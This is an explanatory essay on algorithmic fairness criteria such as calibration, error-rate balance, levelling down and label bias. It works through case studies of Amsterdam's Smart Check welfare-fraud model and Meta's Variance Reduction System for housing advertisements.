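In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends comparing error rates. She argues that calibration and predictive parity concern what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. A juror might be equally confident in a criminal and a civil trial that John punched Bill, but vote to acquit John in the first and hold him liable in the second, because wrongly convicting him is a much worse mistake than wrongly holding him liable.

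Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which she takes to reflect how a system weighs the two kinds of mistake. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied his ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to black defendants would be discriminating. In Broward County, the ratio of error rates was about 1.6 for black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%), so COMPAS leaned towards overestimating risk for black defendants and underestimating it for white defendants.

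However, an unequal ratio doesn't prove that a system applied unequal rules. In the coin example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor uses a single threshold. The lender in an earlier section also used a single threshold, approving everybody with a better than even chance of repaying. Its ratio was 1 in group A and about 0.12 in group B because the two groups had different spreads of risk.

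Hellman says that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but are not themselves unfair. The data may be biased, or the algorithm may be compounding an earlier injustice. Her preferred remedy is to make the algorithm more accurate, which developers can sometimes do by letting it use race. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black defendants, and an algorithm that can't use race has to give housing the same weight for both groups.

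Mulligan and colleagues similarly regard each statistical criterion as a measure of one type of unfairness that a reasonable system should avoid, and warn against mistaking it for a sufficient condition for fairness. Demographic parity, for example, can detect unequal acceptance rates, but a model that chooses men on their merits and women at random can still satisfy it.

Fleisher develops this idea into a procedure. Evaluators first decide which moral principles matter in a setting and gather what they know about it. They then work out what results a fair system would produce there. If the actual results differ, they have evidence of unfairness, which more information can strengthen or cancel. For instance, if a college's admission scores are not calibrated by race, evaluators should be suspicious, but less so once they learn that the college designed the scores to make up for past exclusion.

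The same criterion can therefore matter in one setting and not in another. Fleisher would expect calibration from a credit score that helps consumers judge whether they can afford a loan. If base rates differ, unequal false positive rates would not be evidence against the score. For a tool that helps decide who waits for trial in jail, he gives more weight to false positive rates, because they show who bears the burden of needless detention.

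This account can accommodate conflicting criteria, since two pieces of evidence can point in opposite directions without contradiction. It is less helpful to people who want a verdict. Corbett-Davies and Goel would expect any good risk tool to have unequal error rates in Broward County, so they would learn little from finding a gap. Fleisher attributes the unequal base rates themselves to unfair social structures, so for him the gap is evidence of injustice. They may both be right, because an accurate tool can record the effects of an unjust society. If so, changing the tool's error rates would not remove the injustice.

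### Levelling down

A system can also satisfy a criterion by treating some people worse and nobody better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods do this, and that their developers rarely report or justify it.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have cancer, and a screening model finds 90 of the cases in group A but only 70 in group B. A hospital wants equal true positive rates. It could raise the threshold for A, which would miss 20 more cancers but prevent 10 false alarms. Or it could lower the threshold for B, which would find 20 more cancers but cause 300 more false alarms.

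| | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Change in false alarms | Change in total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 70 | none | none |
| Find fewer in A | 70 | 70 | −10 | +10 |
| Find more in B | 90 | 90 | +300 | +280 |
| Find at least 85% in each group | 90 | 85 | +150 | +135 |

The second and third rows both satisfy equal opportunity. An algorithm that minimises total mistakes will choose the second row over the third, because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. It meets the constraint by missing 20 more cancers in A, and patients in B gain nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that, in practice, methods tend to combine the two approaches, improving results for one group and worsening them for the other.

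The objection to making one group worse off applies only when its loss does not cause the other group's gain. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer who can interview only 20 people, where turning away a candidate from a favoured group makes room for somebody else. Missing a cancer in group A usually does not help anyone else.

Strict egalitarians, who care only about equality, would have to call 70 and 70 an improvement on 90 and 70. Mittelstadt and his colleagues think developers have adopted this position by default because their tools measure gaps, not welfare. Most rival theories of justice conflict with it. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, sufficientarians want everybody to have enough, and pluralist egalitarians balance equality against other goods. None of them has a good reason to leave 20 cancers untreated when doing so helps no one in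 B. Mittelstadt and his colleagues add that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern, can stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and wastes an opportunity to reduce real inequalities.

They would replace the limit on the gap with a minimum rate for every group:

$$\min\ \text{mistakes}\quad\text{subject to}\quad TPR_g\ge 85\%\ \text{ for every group } g$$

Worsening the results for A doesn't help satisfy this constraint, so the algorithm has to improve the results for B, as in the last row of the table. This is clearly better for the patients. But somebody still has to choose the 85% minimum and decide how many false alarms are acceptable. A minimum also doesn't protect people in B from a widening gap. If the hospital later found 99% of cancers in A and 85% in B, the constraint would still hold, but people in B could reasonably feel neglected.

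### When the measure becomes the target

Fleisher compares some uses of fairness constraints to managing the news. A person who sticks her head in the sand changes what she will learn about an approaching danger, but not the danger itself. His example is equalizing COMPAS's false positive rates by raising the scores of white defendants. On ProPublica's figures, this would give a higher-risk rating to about 320 more white defendants who were not going to reoffend. The evidence of unfairness would disappear, but the results for black defendants would not change.

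This is the worry behind Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weerts and colleagues argue that any developer who imposes a fairness constraint assumes their case is an exception. They find that whether this assumption is reasonable depends on why the groups differ and on how the decision affects the people who receive it.

In their view, demographic parity can be justified if the groups have equal potential, unjust circumstances have prevented one group from developing it, and the decision benefits whoever receives it. Interviews for candidates who are all qualified enough could meet these conditions. A treatment with severe side effects would not, because it helps only people who have the disease. If poor access to nutritious food has made a disease more common in one group, treating both groups at the same rate would leave more of that group's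 sick members untreated, adding a second injustice to the first.

Equalized odds is most justified when a model is less accurate for one group. For example, a diagnostic model may rely on symptoms typical of men when the disease presents differently in women. But adjusting the thresholds would equalise the error rates only by making the diagnoses worse for men. Equalized odds is therefore a good way to detect the problem, but enforcing it through thresholds is a poor solution.

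Biased measurement is harder still, as another of their examples shows. An employer trains a model to predict appraisal scores, but managers have been marking women down. Suppose the managers took five points off every woman's score. If men need a score of 70 for an interview, a threshold of 65 for women corrects the bias exactly. Now suppose the managers took ten points off half of the women's scores and nothing off the others. With the same threshold of 65, the employer rejects a woman who deserved 74, because her recorded score is 64, and interviews one who deserved only 66. Interview rates for men and women could be equal in both cases, but only in the first would the employer have treated every woman correctly.

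A constraint therefore works when it reverses the process that caused the gap. To know whether it does, the employer would have to find out how the managers marked women down, which the scores alone do not show.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Most criteria compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which developers call labels. If the labels are wrong, the comparison is wrong too. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that helped select American patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

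Sick people usually need expensive care, but the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Cost therefore understates their need, and Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and his co-authors calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

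A constraint based on the same labels would not have fixed the problem. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients need extra care, but only 50 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients have high costs. A model selects 90% of the high-cost patients in each group.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Need extra care | 100 | 100 |
| Need it and have high costs | 50 | 80 |
| Selected by the model | 45 | 72 |
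| True positive rate for high costs | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate for need | 45% | 72% |

An auditor using the cost data would find that the model satisfies equal opportunity perfectly. The real algorithm passed a comparable test because its scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

Demographic parity does not use labels, but it would have made the disparity worse. Only about 12% of the patients in the study were Black, so selecting Black and white patients at equal rates would have reduced the Black share of extra care from 17.7% to about 12%, even further below the corrected share of 46.5%. The measured bias fell by 84% when the researchers worked with the developer to change the label to a combination of health and cost.

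Jacobs and Wallach would call this a failure of construct validity, meaning that the measure does not capture what it is supposed to measure. One way to test for construct validity is to check whether a measure agrees with other accepted measures of the same construct. Obermeyer and his colleagues did this by comparing risk scores with patients' chronic illnesses, which they could do only because they had medical records as well as bills.

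Other institutions have similar problems with their labels and fewer ways to check them. Weerts and her co-authors mention a bank whose clerks are more lenient about repayment deadlines with men, so women have more late payments on record. Equal opportunity would then protect fewer of the women who are good borrowers. The bank could at least compare due dates with payment dates, but a court has little to compare its arrest records with.

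The same test applies to the fairness criteria, because equal error rates are a way of measuring fairness, which nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach think an assessment of a measure should include the consequences of using it. Some consequences of using a fairness constraint appear only after the decision.

### After the loan

Demographic parity and equal opportunity constrain which borrowers a bank approves, but they don't measure how a loan affects the borrower, who may be worse off if she defaults than if the bank had refused her. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model this effect using credit scores that rise when borrowers repay and fall when they default. They prove that imposing either criterion can lower a group's average score in cases where an unconstrained lender would not have lowered it.

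The lender with a single threshold shows how this can happen. In group B, 20 people have an 80% chance of repaying and get loans, while 80 people have a 20% chance and do not. Suppose that repaying raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Each additional loan to someone with a 20% chance then changes that person's score by an average of

$$0.2\times75-0.8\times150=-105\ \text{points}$$

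In group A, the lender approves 50 people in 100 and its true positive rate is 80%. If it matches either figure by lending more in group B, the results are:

| | Loans in B | Repaid | Defaulted | Average change in score, all of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 20 | 16 | 4 | +6 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 22 | 28 | −26 |
| Equal opportunity | 68 | 26 | 42 | −44 |

Either constraint turns a small gain for the group into a large loss. Equal opportunity causes the larger loss here, even though only it takes repayment into account, because the lender has to approve 48 borrowers who are unlikely to repay in order to find about ten more who will. Fewer people in B will qualify for a loan next year because their scores will be lower.

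The result depends on who the additional borrowers are. At these rewards and penalties, a loan raises a borrower's score on average if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A cautious lender might refuse people with a 75% chance, because a default costs it much more than it would earn in interest. A constraint that made it approve them would raise their scores by about 19 points on average. Constraints can also help when scores underestimate a group. If the 80 people whom the lender rated at 20% actually had a 75% chance of repaying, the additional loans would raise their scores on average too. Liu, Dean and their co-authors find that this kind of measurement error widens the range of cases in which fairness criteria work well.

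Their simple model follows people through only one round of lending and treats a credit score as a measure of how well someone is doing, which ignores what the borrower bought with the money. But it is enough to refute the assumption that a fairness constraint does no harm to the group it is supposed to protect. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead directly study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

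### The model and its setting

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, Boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general diagnosis. Computer scientists simplify problems by abstraction, which means specifying a component's inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. The paper argues that this fails for fairness because fairness belongs to the whole arrangement of people, rules and software. It describes several resulting traps, including leaving out the people who act on a model's predictions and overlooking how a new tool changes the institution that adopts it. For example, a court that receives a precise risk score for every defendant may start to give more weight to risk and less to things nobody has scored, such as a defendant's need for treatment.

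In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) object to developers reasoning about injustice by imagining a perfectly just world and treating every departure from it as a gap to be closed. Demographic parity fits this pattern. Mulligan and colleagues say it is better understood as an ideal, because equal rates would arise naturally in a fairer world. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that comparing the real world with an ideal doesn't show what caused the difference, who is responsible for it or what would help.

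Lenders in two hypothetical towns approve 50% of applicants from group A and 38% from group B. In the first town, loan officers mislay documents from group B applicants, so good borrowers appear to have incomplete files. In the second, employers pay people in group B less, and many applicants from that group cannot afford the repayments. Requiring equal approval rates would close the gap in both towns. In the first, this would give loans to people who should already have had them, but in the second it would give people on low wages debts that they may be unable to repay.

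Hedden would keep predictions accurate and correct injustice elsewhere, for example through criminal justice reform or different risk thresholds for different groups. He compares this to road pricing. A city that charges drivers to enter the centre at busy times may worry about poorer commuters. It could exempt them, but he thinks it would do better to keep the simple charge and cut their income tax.

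Defenders of constraints can answer that the people who build models usually have no power over taxes or criminal justice. Hedden concedes this. A company that sells a risk tool can only advise courts on how to use it, and some reforms are politically impossible. He accepts that in such cases there can be good reason to modify even a fair algorithm to reduce harm. Leaving a model unconstrained also involves a value judgement, because, as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, training for accuracy already reflects a view about what matters. Critics who give examples of harm are also implicitly comparing the constrained model with an alternative, and that alternative is often an unconstrained model in the same unjust setting.

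This answer justifies only some constraints. Fleisher thinks that enforcing a criterion can help if both the algorithm itself causes the unfairness, for instance because its training data misrepresent a group, and the main harm comes from its new mistakes. The lender in the first town is in roughly that position, and a constraint would help its applicants while it finds out what is happening to their documents. The lender in the second town would do more good by offering smaller or longer loans that people on low wages can repay.

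## What happened when institutions imposed fairness constraints?

Most of the banks, hospitals and employers in the last section were invented, which made it possible to see exactly what a constraint did. Two real institutions have released enough information for outsiders to check the effects of their constraints. Amsterdam tried to make a welfare model treat migrants fairly, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in an American court to show housing advertisements more evenly to different groups.

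A fairness constraint can fail in three ways. An institution can choose the wrong criterion, one that would not address people's main complaint even if the system met it perfectly. It can choose a suitable criterion and fail to meet it. Or it can meet the criterion and find that the people it meant to help are no better off. More data or a better algorithm may help the institution meet a suitable criterion, but will do little if the criterion is wrong.

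### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's officials wanted to investigate fewer people than their caseworkers did, find more errors among those they investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

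Investigators can demand an applicant's bank statements, summon her to city hall and visit her home, and her payments may be delayed in the meantime. According to the city's figures, more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and had it flag every application that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by a newsroom that obtained the code and had the city run tests on its data, gives these results for the first version:

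| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Flagged, among those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Did not warrant investigation, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. COMPAS showed a similar pattern. Its false positive rate was much higher for black defendants, but among the defendants it rated higher-risk, it was wrong slightly more often about white defendants. The impossibility theorems apply here too, because the figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation.

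The city chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so each group should bear the same burden of them. They rejected the last row because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions rather than their effect on vulnerable groups.

This is a sensible reason, and it starts from the harm instead of from a standard list of criteria. But the false positive share describes what happens to a group as a whole, which can differ from what happens to its honest members. If $p$ is the share of a group whose applications warrant investigation, then

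$$\text{false positive share}=(1-p)\times\text{false positive rate}$$

If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applications that were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, the model would have met the city's criterion. But only 40.3% of non-Dutch applications did not warrant investigation, so the false positive rate for that group would have been $13.7/40.3=34\%$, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants whose applications did not warrant investigation would still have been more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants in the same position.

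### The correction and the pilot

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged. The test had no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

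The city also measured its caseworkers by the same standard, which institutions seldom do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model. They wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. The model had learned from the city's past investigations, but it had not simply copied the pattern of the caseworkers' mistakes.

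The data scientists used Kamiran and Calders's method to reweight the model's training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants who had warranted investigation and more to Western applicants who had. They corrected for nothing else. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

Other gaps grew, and groups differed more in how often their flags were wrong. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened. The city told the reporters that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned in a letter that reweighting by migration background could leave women with that background, or just those of them in certain postcodes, worse off. Kearns and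 colleagues call this problem fairness gerrymandering.

The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. According to the entry, one employee decided whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. A wrong flag therefore did not always lead to an investigation. The city's criterion applied to the flags, so it would have equalised the burden on applicants only if staff dismissed wrong flags equally often in every group.

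When the corrected model processed nearly 1,600 applications, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, which matched the caseworkers' biases.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Reweighting does not guarantee that later decisions will be fair, and the training data were unusual in that more than half of the cases warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for the pilot, which would explain why the model flagged too many people but not why it flagged the wrong groups.

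Chance may have contributed to the pilot's result. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women, a difference of 22%. An unbiased model would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in five. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, it would do so about one time in twenty. The pilot may therefore be weaker evidence of a new bias than it seems. It was still a good reason to stop, because the city had to be able to show that the model met the criterion. The project manager, Paul de Koning, admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

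More testing might have closed the gap between groups, but the model also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better than they were at its main task, finding applications that warranted investigation. The city's fairness criterion could not show these problems because it only compared groups.

In early November 2023, according to Open Research Amsterdam, an adviser who had monitored the project recommended ending it. He argued that the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot later that month. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

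Applicants then went back to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". His complaint is reasonable, because cancelling the model protected applicants from its mistakes but did not correct the caseworkers' mistakes. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

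### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

Lighthouse Reports concludes from the reweighting that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, and says that mathematics guarantees this when base rates differ. But the impossibility theorems only rule out eliminating certain gaps at the same time. They don't rule out narrowing several of them at once.

The newsroom's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had randomly cancelled one in five of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants.

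| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | After cancelling a fifth of non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| Did not warrant investigation, among those flagged | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Three gaps shrink and the fourth stays the same, because cancelling flags at random removes the same proportion of right and wrong ones. This would not have been a good policy, because about seven of every 100 non-Dutch applicants would have escaped an investigation their applications warranted, and the city would have had to look up people's nationality and then hold a lottery. Fewer errors would have been detected, but no other measure of fairness in the table gets worse.

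Amsterdam's reweighting increased other gaps, as the newsroom found, but that result came from one method applied to one dataset. Before testing the model on real applicants, the city could have looked for a version with smaller gaps on several measures, for parents as well as migrants.

### What the Participation Council asked for

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not. City employees presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its feedback, they reduced the number of variables and excluded some that might introduce bias, such as age. The council then withdrew, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should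 be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, and thought the group was too emotional about the benefits system. But the letter makes a definite argument that can be put into numbers. Suppose that 970 of every 1,000 applications are in order. A model with a false positive rate of 26%, the first version's rate for Dutch applicants, would wrongly flag about 250 people while looking for the 30 whose applications are not in order. Equalising the wrong flags between groups would change who was wrongly flagged, but would not necessarily reduce the number of people affected.

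The city could have addressed part of this objection with a different criterion. It could have capped the false positive rate at 2% for every group, which would have allowed about 19 wrong flags per 1,000 applications, and abandoned the model if it could not find enough errors under that cap. The city did act on the council's requests about variables, which were even easier to meet because a list of permitted inputs was enough.

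Other objections would have remained whichever fairness criterion the city chose. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. Meeting that concern would take accessible staff and a working appeals process. The demand to stop the experiment was about whether the city should use people's past behaviour at all to predict whom to investigate, so no condition on the predictions could satisfy it.

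Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said the group had always considered the existing system, with its caseworkers, discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living, recipients' duty to document every change in their circumstances, and officials' distrust of them. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Being flagged would then have led to help, and a wrong flag would have done much less harm.

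The council thought the city was wrong to expect a fairness criterion to settle the matter. Open Research Amsterdam lists the project among its examples of citizen participation and credits the council with "valuable input". The council did give valuable input on the variables, but after hearing its answer to the question it cared about most, the city continued the project for another 20 months.

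### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing, including in advertisements for it. The lawsuit, summarised in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, accused the company of using algorithms that relied partly on protected traits to decide who saw housing advertisements. Even if a landlord aimed an advertisement at everyone in a city, the algorithms could show it mostly to white users because they predicted those users would find it more relevant. Meta settled within a week, paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

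The system compares two groups of people. The eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's chosen criteria and have recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms. The actual audience consists of those who see this particular one. Meta measures both in impressions, meaning the number of times that users see an advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two audiences:

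$$\text{variance}=\tfrac12\sum_{g}\bigl|\text{eligible share}_g-\text{delivered share}_g\bigr|$$

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is 10%. Moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would bring it to zero. The eligible shares also depend on how much time people spend on the platform. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women see twice as many advertisements overall, the eligible share for women is two thirds, and that is the system's target for their share of impressions.

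Meta's own account of the system, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), points out that this criterion can be classified in two ways. If an advertiser's targeting identifies the people who qualify for an advertisement, matching the eligible audience resembles equal opportunity. If the targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested, it resembles demographic parity. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the dispute between the two criteria becomes one about how to interpret the targeting.

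Meta enforces the criterion by changing bids. Each time there is space for an advertisement on somebody's screen, the candidates compete in an automatic auction, and each one's score is

$$\text{advertiser's bid}\times\text{multiplier}+\text{quality}$$

A learning algorithm sets the multiplier using a numerical summary of the user and a recent measurement of which groups have had too few impressions. It raises or lowers the bid to move the totals towards each group's share of the eligible audience. It does not receive the user's sex or race. To measure the totals by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes and adds random noise to protect privacy.

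Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions of a system for adjusting bids on live traffic for two weeks and measured the share of advertisements with a variance above 10%. The version that could only raise bids reduced that share by 54% for gender and 30% for race. The version that could also lower bids reduced it by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The second version did better on this measure partly because it could withhold an advertisement from people in a group that had already seen it often.

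### The targets and the results

Meta and the government agreed on how many housing advertisements had to stay within a given variance, and the requirements rose in stages. The Justice Department announced that a court would oversee compliance until June 27, 2026. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. The initial targets come from Guidehouse's first report, and the final targets and later results come from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

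| Share of advertisements with | Initial target | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded every target. Guidehouse, the reviewer, tested Meta's methods on artificial data and looked for sampling errors that might have inflated the results, but found none large enough to matter. However, it calculated the official figures from totals that Meta supplied, and Meta had proposed the firm for the role and paid for its work.

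Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, buying advertisements as ordinary customers. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as a housing advertisement, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Because Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements, they instead used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They showed these to audiences of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20.

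Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system, so there was less to correct.

These results support Guidehouse's finding, but less strongly than they appear to. Outsiders cannot see the eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the audiences of the advertisements that ran with the system on. Those audiences were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The experiment shows that the system delivers very different advertisements to similar audiences, but it does not show that those audiences match the ones the settlement requires.

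On this evidence, housing advertisements are the clearest success among these attempts to enforce a criterion. Meta had a numerical target, a deadline and a court that could intervene, and it met the target at a far larger scale than an experiment with 200 loan applicants.

The results were different for job and credit advertisements, to which Meta had extended the system voluntarily, without making such a promise. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair product advertisement under those labels, Black users made up 55% to 60% of its audience, compared with 60% to 65% with the system off and 43% to 44% under the housing label. The variance stayed above 10%, so an employer or job seeker who assumed that the housing standard applied to jobs would have been mistaken.

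### What the targets left out

A system can meet the settlement's criterion without giving more people access to housing advertisements, because the criterion counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the advertisement.

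The targets also count every advertisement equally, regardless of how many impressions it received. Up to 19% of the larger housing advertisements may exceed a variance of 10% by race. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the 1.3 billion impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the target while exempting most impressions. Nobody has shown that it did so, but Guidehouse's calculation of coverage would not have revealed it.

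The system also did not cover everyone the lawsuit was about. The complaint alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets concern only sex and estimated race. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) objects that this leaves out people such as disabled users and those who face discrimination because of a combination of traits. She would require platforms to measure how many people in each group an advertisement reaches, to include large campaigns, and to give outside auditors enough data to check the results.

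These are faults in the criterion, and they could all have occurred even if Meta complied fully. Imana and colleagues also found that complying made advertising more expensive. With the system on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the price of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%.

In the tests with the hair product advertisement, the group that had been missing out often did not gain from that loss. Some people might accept the loss if that group did gain. The researchers compared the advertisement's reach by race in three audiences and by gender in three more. In four of these six comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement when the system was on. The settlement allows this levelling down because it does not require the total number of impressions to stay the same.

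The tests were small, and an advertisement for shampoo is an imperfect substitute for one for a flat. The two versions of each advertisement also had to be shown to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers may therefore explain part of the difference within any single pair, though it is less likely to explain an average over 36 pairs. None of the studies followed users long enough to find out whether anyone rented or bought a home as a result, which is presumably the outcome the Fair Housing Act is meant to protect.

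### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested whether overriding Meta's predictions about relevance always leaves advertisers worse off by comparing Meta's system with a much simpler method. They divided the same $20 equally between four campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people in each group than a single campaign with Meta's system, and at a lower cost per person. The loss of reach therefore resulted from how Meta had chosen to meet the criterion, and a different method might have avoided it.

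The method has its own problems, and the researchers do not present it as a finished solution. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. If it costs $12 to reach a thousand women and $8 to reach a thousand men, then $5 for each group will reach about 420 women and 625 men. Each added trait also multiplies the number of campaigns. Two sexes, four racial categories and five age bands require 40, each with a fortieth of the budget. Landlords could not run these campaigns themselves, because most do not know the race of their audience and the settlement forbids Meta to let housing advertisers target people by protected traits. Meta would have to divide the budget for them, using the same estimates of race it uses now.

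Dividing the budget between groups would at least be easier to understand. Meta does not currently tell advertisers how it has changed their bids or what the changes cost them. With a divided budget, an advertiser could see how much money went to each group and how many people it reached, and an auditor could check both figures.

Neither method asks users what they want to see. Ebadolahi wants platforms to learn and act on people's preferences about advertisements for housing, jobs and credit. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for these advertisements but keep them for ordinary products. A woman looking for a flat could then see what was available in her city, regardless of what Meta's algorithms predicted about her interests.

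## Who decides which criterion applies?

City officials chose the fairness criterion for Amsterdam's welfare model, and Meta and the US government negotiated the criterion for Meta's housing advertisements. In most organisations, far fewer people take part in the choice, and they may keep no written record of it.

### The choice in practice

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries, about how fairness concerns become software requirements. Ten participants started from the data, for example by rebalancing it when it contained too few people from some group. Three described putting the concern in measurable form, and one of their teams broke its results down by gender, age and region. Only two described definitions informed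 by stakeholders or experts, and for one of them, a data scientist in telecommunications, the stakeholder was the company's finance department.

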